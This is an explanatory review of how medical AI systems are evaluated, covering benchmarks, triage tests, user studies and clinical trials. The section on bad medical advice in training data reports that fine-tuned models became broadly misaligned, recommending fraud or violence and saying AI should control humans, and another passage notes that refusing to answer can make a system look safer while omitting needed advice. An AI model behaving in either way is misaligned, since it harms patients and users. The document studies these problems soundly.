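| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These scores are adjusted for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

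The original HealthBench may no longer distinguish well between the strongest models. OpenAI believes it is approaching a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences come mostly from imperfect criteria and grading, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. Before the September correction, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 63.4 for the new model on HealthBench Professional. A configuration error apparently changed that score by 1.3 points, as much as the model's whole gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on the original HealthBench. The same page reports 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its competitors' models and graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4, so an independent rerun would be more convincing.

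OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors, in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI wrote replies to representative health conversations. A separate panel preferred the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, on every criterion, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This is good evidence about written replies. But as The Decoder reported of an earlier comparison of this kind, doctors don't normally write chat-style responses, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they care for patients. OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses flagged for a factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the share itself, so patients can't tell from this figure how often to expect an error.

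### Harm from what the answer leaves out

When a system is scored by the percentage of points it earns, failing to mention an ambulance counts much the same as several smaller failures. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the harm that would follow if someone carried out a system's advice and did nothing else. They built 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated every action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). The team counted an error as severe only when all three raters agreed.

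In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

In tests from mid-2026, Wu and colleagues ran 20 prominent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test. The clinical tools did better than the leading general-purpose models. Telling the general-purpose models to be thorough improved their scores, but the same instruction made the clinical tools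 worse, probably because the tools' developers had already tuned their instructions.

The omission figure may overstate the problem, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it, and because many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway. The unanimity rule may lower the figure, since it excludes errors that only two of the three raters thought severe. *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from wrong actions in the six models it tested. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 on the
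 study's scale for omission harm and 0.09 on its scale for harm from wrong actions. Claude Opus assigned these scores, but it was also one of the six models and received the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

When a system declines to answer, it omits all the advice it could have given. If a test counted only wrong statements, a developer could make a system look safer by having it decline more often. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would carry potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following any of the models. But doing nothing is an easy alternative to beat, and the doctors who sent these questions were waiting for a specialist's reply. A fairer comparison would include that reply and the delay.

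The study also tested consistency. For each case, specialists chose ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the advice. Every model scored worse on the altered cases, though the clinical tools' scores fell less. A hospital's patients will differ from the test cases in many irrelevant details like these, so the hospital should probably expect somewhat worse results than those published.

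### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

Triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, has a small set of possible answers and serious consequences. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues were testing it through the ordinary web interface for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). According to their log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with test results and vital signs and one without. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. This produced 960 prompts, each in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within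 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency room now.

In cases with a single correct answer, the system was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right in only 35% of the cases suitable for home monitoring and unnecessarily sent the rest to a doctor. In emergencies it was right 48% of the time and advised less urgent care in the other 52%.

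The last figure drew the most attention, but it rests on just two conditions. It represents 33 of 64 responses, 28 about one patient with worsening asthma and five about one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In further prompts about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room all 128 times. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies and underestimated ones that were still developing. In the asthma case, it repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

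Two other results have had less attention but are at least as worrying. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, a message about crisis services appeared in all 16 conversations without blood test results but in none of the 16 with them, although these results have no bearing on whether such a patient needs a crisis line.

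In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the emergency result came from the test itself. The original prompt required a letter as the answer, limited the system to the information in the message, and did not allow clarifying questions. They ran the 60 basic cases on six models available by April 2026 (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), changing the wording and the answer format separately.

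| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Overall accuracy | Under-triage in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with the original restrictions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage in the patient-style version had advised the patient to see a doctor within 48 hours, typically that same day. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency room if they were high or the patient couldn't check. The two grading models had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they recorded this advice as the 24-to-48-hour level. When the same message required the models to answer with a letter, they all chose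 the emergency room. A physician who reviewed a small sample of the answers considered most of them safe and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency room.

This re-run means the 52% can't be used as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly, not through ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that changing the format may also have changed what the models actually recommended. They also ran the 60 cases without the variations in which relatives played down the symptoms. In a smaller check, they ran all 16 variations of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without test results. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of the 16 asthma prompts and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis prompts.

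Their results also show a useful alternative to answering or declining. About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient could check, and 37% asked the patient a question. Such answers keep most of the value that a refusal would lose, provided that the patient can do the check and understands the result. They score badly on single-turn tests, which end before the patient replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore propose tests with scripted patient replies.

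### Bad medical advice in training data

The errors discussed so far came from models whose developers were trying to make them accurate. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues deliberately trained chat models to answer health questions with harmful advice that sounds plausible. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. The retrained models sometimes recommended fraud or violence, or said that AI should control humans. Training on bad financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports had similar effects, and across the three datasets up to 40% of the answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to give such answers.

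A likely explanation is that a general habit of giving harmful answers fits the training examples as well as a habit limited to medicine, and is easier to learn. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with morally bad characters in its original training text and grew stronger after training on bad advice. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

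Bad examples in training data can do damage well beyond the subject they cover. A hospital or company that adapts a model should therefore have clinicians check samples of the data for harmful advice, and be especially careful with scraped forum posts or text from another model. After training, it should test the model on non-medical questions about honesty and harm as well as on medicine, since a medical exam would miss most of this damage. In Turner and colleagues' experiments all of the advice was bad, whereas real clinical notes contain occasional mistakes among mostly sound decisions. The experiments give a reason to check the data, but they don't show that a few errors will corrupt a model.

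### What a high score licenses

A high score on a good test is a reason to consider a system for the kind of question the test covered. A low score is often more decisive, because a system that fails on tidy written cases is unlikely to do better on messier ones.

The score applies to the version and settings that the evaluator tested. When Wu and colleagues typed cases into clinical products by hand, the products scored lower than they had through the developers' programming interfaces wherever both results were available. The tests took place on different dates, which may explain part of the gap, but a hospital should still test the product it buys.

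Evaluators also need to check automated graders' absolute scores against clinicians' judgments. *No-Harm-Jury* cites an experiment in which different models, acting as judges, showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues' grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, probably because it had the narrower task of matching each recommendation to a list of specific actions.

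A system with a perfect test score may still fail in rare cases. If it makes no errors in $n$ independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For the 128 textbook emergencies that ChatGPT Health got right, that upper limit would be 2.3%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 128 prompts were variations on four conditions. To show that a system misses fewer than one emergency in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent cases with no misses.

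Scores on written cases do not measure what patients will do with the answers. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician who directs a centre on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, calls performance in real-world triage the litmus test and considers human clinicians still better at it. A high score also does not qualify a system to act as an agent, because an agent must find the relevant facts itself as well.

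## Testing whether patients and clinicians make good use of the answers

Suppose the chatbot answers the woman on amlodipine perfectly. It explains the limit on simvastatin, suggests that she call her pharmacist, and warns her not to stop her blood-pressure tablets. But she notices the words "muscle damage", stops taking both drugs that evening and calls nobody. The answer would still get full marks on an exam or a grading rubric. In a closed-ended role, a person makes the decision, so the system's effect on her health also depends on what she tells it, what she takes from the reply and what she does next. Evaluators can learn about these only by watching people use the system.

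### The Oxford study of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from hay fever to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a reader should consider.

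The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and for each chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind the choice. This produced 600 responses per group.

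When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

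The researchers also checked how often a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversation, to find out where the exchange went wrong.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
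| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In nearly a third of cases, the model never mentioned a relevant condition. In about another third, the model mentioned one but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. A reply that lists several possibilities without saying which fits best leaves users with a difficult judgment they are poorly equipped to make.

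Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made errors. Two people described the bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

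The results for conditions are better evidence of a communication problem than the results for the level of care. The models were wrong about the level of care almost half the time even when given all the facts, so participants who followed their advice would still have made many mistakes.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The researchers scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores. A developer who relied on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated how well people would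 do overall and worked on the wrong scenarios.

### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues' study can be criticized for using old models. They collected the data between August and October 2024 and first posted the study in April 2025. They accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using those models would make better decisions.

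No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models and human participants. Newer models handle informal language well. In a preliminary study of 17 scenarios, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that five recent models chose the right level of care in 70.1% of cases when the message was in a patient's style, compared with 63.6% when it was in an exam format. But the researchers supplied those messages, so the result is weak evidence of what a frightened person would leave out.

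The objection is a good reason not to quote 34.5% as the success rate of today's chatbot users. Incomplete messages should also cause fewer failures with models that ask more questions. It is less clear that giving models more medical knowledge would help people pick the right suggestion out of a reply, since the older models often included the right suggestion and people still missed it.

The design of a chatbot's conversations can affect how well it helps patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. The trial compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that led people through set steps to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's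 circumstances than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

Patients can feel prepared and still decide badly, however, so their ratings are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly better than others, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. For ChatGPT, laypeople found the answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The lay group was tiny and averaged about 25 years old, but a developer who optimised for patients' ratings could easily end up with answers that are pleasant to read and less accurate.

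### Getting clinicians to act on good advice

Clinicians also leave good advice unused, even though they know more medicine than the public. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of the physicians consult a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

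Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, had the same difficulty in real care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 Penda gave these officers a tool called AI Consult, which commented on a visit when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and an audit found many cases where they had not acted on correct advice.

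Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes an entry such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a safety problem the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. The model's role is still closed-ended, because Penda decided in advance what it checks and the clinician makes every decision.

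Small design choices affected whether clinicians used the advice. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red alerts too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold to keep clinicians from ignoring alerts altogether. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice from a slower, more capable model would have arrived too late to use.

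Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, some with the tool and some without. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found these differences in the group with the tool:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to avoid one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
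| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

After an initial period, Penda began actively helping staff to understand the tool and encouraging them to use it, and the effect grew. Penda was also still improving the software during the initial period, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from training staff. During the study, the share of visits in which the clinicians' first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians may have become better at their work, or may have learned what to type to avoid an alert. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the reviewers saw only the records. Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

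A better record matters mainly if patients do better. In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 4.3% of the others said afterwards that they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The effect probably lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

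The tool did improve what clinicians wrote down. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times higher with it. It is uncertain why this didn't lead to clearly better outcomes, but clinicians left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%.

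The outcome measure also left little room for improvement, because 98% of patients recovered without treatment failure anyway. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant whom she would otherwise have sent home. A 14-day measure could easily miss a benefit like that. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. Few hospitals could run a trial that large, so most will have to use clinicians' decisions as the main measure and watch for serious harm separately.

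### Getting clinicians to reject bad advice

Staff who are encouraged to follow a system may follow it even when it is wrong. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured this risk. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

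Physicians offered the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the altered advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the leading diagnosis alone. This effect occurred even though consulting the model was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult it.

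These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did equally well on those, the loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show whether bad advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, and the course may have helped somewhat. But the course evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice, which should worry any hospital that relies mainly on a training module or, when the system acts as an agent, on a clinician who signs off its decisions.

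Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

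A test therefore has to measure two habits separately, since training that improves one may damage the other. Let $a$ be the share of decisions in which the clinician starts out wrong and the system is right, and $b$ the share in which the clinician starts out right and the system is wrong. If clinicians adopt right advice at a rate $r$ and resist wrong advice at a rate $s$, their accuracy changes by about

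$$a\,r - b\,(1-s)$$

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports all four numbers. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw the answer and cited sources from a system called CORA and could change their own answer. The results were $a = 23.2\%$, $r = 64.3\%$, $b = 6.5\%$ and $s = 64.6\%$, which gives a gain of 12.6 percentage points. Measured accuracy rose by slightly less, 11.8 points (from 70.8% to 82.6%), because physicians also abandoned six right answers when CORA was right.

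The sum is positive mainly because CORA was seldom wrong when the physician was right. A better model would reduce $b$ further. But clinicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, which would reduce $s$ too, so a hospital should measure $s$ again after some months of use.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians and laypeople both deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The physicians in Chanda's experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's suggestion, so they might resist fewer errors in a clinic, where the suggestion may already be on the screen.

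### How the wording sways a decision

Advice can also mislead without containing a factual error. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "rhetorical misalignment" to mean presentation that leads people to worse decisions than a rational reader would make from the same information. The researchers recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each participant answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then revise the answer. After seeing the correct answer, participants explained any change they had made.

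Over 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the models, 2.8% of responses changed from right to wrong. The results varied a good deal by model:

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 3 8B (supervised version) | 15.1% | 6.6% |

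Some of the harm occurred even when the model's answer was correct. Participants who started out right switched to a wrong answer 5.6% of the time when the model was correct, compared with 10.3% when it was wrong. One participant correctly reasoned that a patient with earwax heard well and needed nothing done, but switched after the model's analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers classified, people had deferred to the model as a reliable or expert source.

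Wording plausibly caused some of these changes, but the human experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The models differed in what they told people as well as how they worded it, and participants explained themselves after learning whether they had been right, so hindsight may have shaped their explanations. Cheng and colleagues held the facts constant in a further experiment, but with simulated decision-makers. The gap between "rational" and "biased" readers in that experiment was 6.4 percentage points for the small Llama 3.1 8B and under one point for GPT-5.1. Simulated patients predicted real people badly in the Oxford study, so a more convincing test would randomly assign clinicians to read the same facts in one of two wordings.

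### Designing a test with users

For the simvastatin question, a developer could recruit adults who take several medicines and give each a scenario with a list of symptoms and pictures of the pill bottles. One group would question the system in their own words, while a comparison group would use whatever they would use at home. Everyone would then say what they would do that evening, such as keep taking both drugs, stop one or call the pharmacist. Pharmacists would agree on the acceptable choices beforehand, and each participant's choice would be scored against them.

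Such a test is affordable. Detecting a rise from 44% to 54% in correct decisions takes about 390 independent responses per group at the usual 80% power. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, though the doctors' time and the software cost extra. Participants reading about an illness are calmer than people who have it, so good results should lead to a closely watched trial with real patients before wide release.

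The developer should also record whether each person supplied the necessary facts and whether the reply contained the right advice. If people rarely mention their simvastatin dose, the system needs to ask for it. If the reply states the dose limit and people still overlook it, the reply should put the limit first and list fewer other possibilities.

Some scenarios should contain deliberately wrong advice, in some cases with a convincing citation, and the developer should report separately how often people adopt right advice and resist wrong advice. When physicians in Chanda's experiment thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 otherwise. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may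 have read the sources more favorably. Still, a list of references evidently isn't enough to protect people from wrong advice. It would be better to show the exact line of the label that limits simvastatin to 20 mg with amlodipine, next to the dose the system assumed, so that the woman can compare both with her own bottle.

Doctors routinely ask for missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A closed-ended system needs only a small part of that skill, perhaps asking one or two questions before it answers. A test can hide a decisive fact in the scenario, such as the 40 mg on the simvastatin bottle, and count how often the system gets the user to mention it. The test should also count the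 people who give up before they get an answer, since every extra question makes that more likely.

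## Testing a system that conducts the consultation itself

A closed-ended system may need to ask for one missing fact, such as the simvastatin dose, and the patient's question shows which fact that is. A system that conducts the consultation starts with much less information. If a patient writes "my chest hurts", the system has to choose every question after that, recognize danger signs, deal with vague or untrue answers, and decide when it has enough information. Its conclusion depends on the facts it collects, so an evaluator has to test its questions as well as its conclusion.

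Patients often unintentionally make it hard to identify their main problem. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, point out that a patient who feels "dizzy" may mean that the room is spinning, that they are unsteady, or that they might faint. A patient who mentions both last week and this morning may mean that a symptom began last week and got worse this morning, or may have made a mistake. Some patients start with the problem that is easiest to describe and mention a more serious one only if asked.

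### A consultation for chest pain

Suppose a 52-year-old man who strained a chest muscle moving a wardrobe on Saturday opens his clinic's intake chatbot. For three weeks he has also had a tightness across his chest when he climbs stairs. It goes away when he rests and comes on a little sooner each week. He doesn't mention the tightness because he thinks he is just unfit, but this pattern can mean that the heart isn't getting enough blood, and it needs urgent assessment.

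1. He writes that his chest has hurt since he moved the wardrobe, which gives the system a likely cause straight away.
2. The system asks where the pain is and what brings it on. He describes a sore spot on the left that hurts when he twists.
3. It asks whether pressing on the spot hurts. It does, which also fits a strain.
4. It asks about fever, cough and breathlessness. He truthfully says no to all three, because he is sitting on the sofa.
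5. It could now ask whether he ever gets chest discomfort when he walks uphill or climbs stairs. It doesn't, because a strain explains everything he has said.
6. It tells him that he has probably strained a muscle and should call if the pain lasts more than a week. Its summary for the clinic ends with "no other symptoms".

A doctor who checks this conclusion against the summary will probably agree with it, and the diagnosis does fit the pain the man described. The words "no other symptoms" also hide the error, because they suggest that he answered a question the system never asked. Sorin and Klang recommend that a summary record a symptom as denied only if the patient actually denied it. A reviewer could find the missing question only by comparing the full conversation with a list of questions to ask about chest pain, or by talking to the man.

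Measures of calibration would miss the error too. Suppose that 2% of patients who give the same answers have a heart problem. A system that is 98% confident of a harmless cause is then perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that 60% of the patients with a heart problem would say yes to the question about stairs, and 5% of the others would. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a heart problem after a yes is

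$$P(\text{heart} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.20$$

If the patient answers no, the risk falls to about 0.9%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how one question can separate a small high-risk group from a large low-risk one. A system that doesn't ask the question gives both groups the same reassurance.

Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, describe a whole consultation in these terms. The patient's true state is hidden, and the system holds a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability it gives to each possible state $s$ after turn $t$. When it takes an action $a_{t-1}$, such as asking a question, and receives an answer $o_t$, it updates the belief:

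$$b_t(s') \propto Z(o_t \mid s', a_{t-1}) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

Here $Z$ is the probability of that answer from a patient in state $s'$, and $T$ accounts for changes in the patient's state during the conversation. The system should choose the questions that lead to the best expected result for the patient, so it should stop when no remaining question is likely enough to change what the patient should do, rather than when it is confident of a diagnosis. At step 5 the system had good reason to be confident of a strain, but a yes would have changed its advice from waiting a week to getting help that day.

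### Turning written cases into conversations

Early tests of this skill reused exam cases. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes CRAFT-MD, a framework by Johri and colleagues, as a test of whether a model can lead a conversation, take a complete history and reach a diagnosis. They turned 2,000 written cases from 12 specialties into conversations in which one language model played the patient and the model under test had to ask for the facts. Models that did well on the written cases did worse in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports a similar drop on neurosurgery exam questions. The models tested in CRAFT-MD, such as GPT-4, are now old, so the framework is useful today mainly for its method.

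In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with only a short description of each case. It could then ask questions or request tests, each of which had a price, and another model with the full case revealed only what the system asked for. Microsoft's system, built around OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, or 85.5% when set up for maximum accuracy. Experienced physicians averaged 20%.

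The gap is large, but the physicians couldn't look anything up or consult a colleague, as they normally would for such rare diseases. The test is good evidence that a system can choose informative questions and tests. It is much weaker evidence that a system can interview patients, because the model holding the case gave well-organised answers, whereas a patient might hide embarrassing symptoms or assume they are just unfit.

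### How developers build and grade simulated patients

Yu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *MedKGEval*, describe one way to produce simulated patients in large numbers. They start with a database that links diseases to symptoms and drugs. For each test, software picks a disease, retrieves its symptoms and removes those that conflict or seem irrelevant. A language model then plays a patient with a given age, history and way of speaking. It reveals one or two symptoms per round, and another model grades the interview:

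| Score for history-taking | What the system collected |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Irrelevant information that can't support any diagnosis |
| 1 | Some of the main facts, but not those that tell similar diseases apart |
| 2 | The key features of the disease, through structured questions |

The man with chest pain would be an easy case in this design. The simulated patient volunteers symptoms whether or not the system asks about them, so he would mention the tightness on the stairs after a few rounds. He would also have only one disease, so no muscle strain would distract the system.

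Other developers use trained actors, who follow a script so that every doctor or system meets the same patient. Actors are more lifelike, but they have learned their symptoms in advance and have no reason to leave early. Simulated patients of both kinds are usually more cooperative, articulate and consistent than sick people. In the Oxford study, a language model playing the patient got much better results from the chatbots than real people did.

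A developer can make the simulation harder by having the patient withhold the danger sign unless the system asks about it directly, use vague words, change an answer halfway through or stop replying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, a Chinese system that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The developers created 600 virtual patients from real cases, and five clinicians checked every profile. The developers also told the patient model to imitate communication problems that patients and health workers had described. A harder simulation should reveal more faults, but only those triggered by behaviour that somebody thought to include.

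### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has gone through several of these tests. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with primary care physicians in 159 scenarios, with actors playing the patients. Graders used criteria that medical bodies apply to doctors, including the UK Royal College of Physicians' mark sheets for history-taking. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the physicians and got favourable ratings for most of the consultation. But everyone communicated by text chat, which doctors rarely use for consultations, so the comparison probably favoured AMIE.

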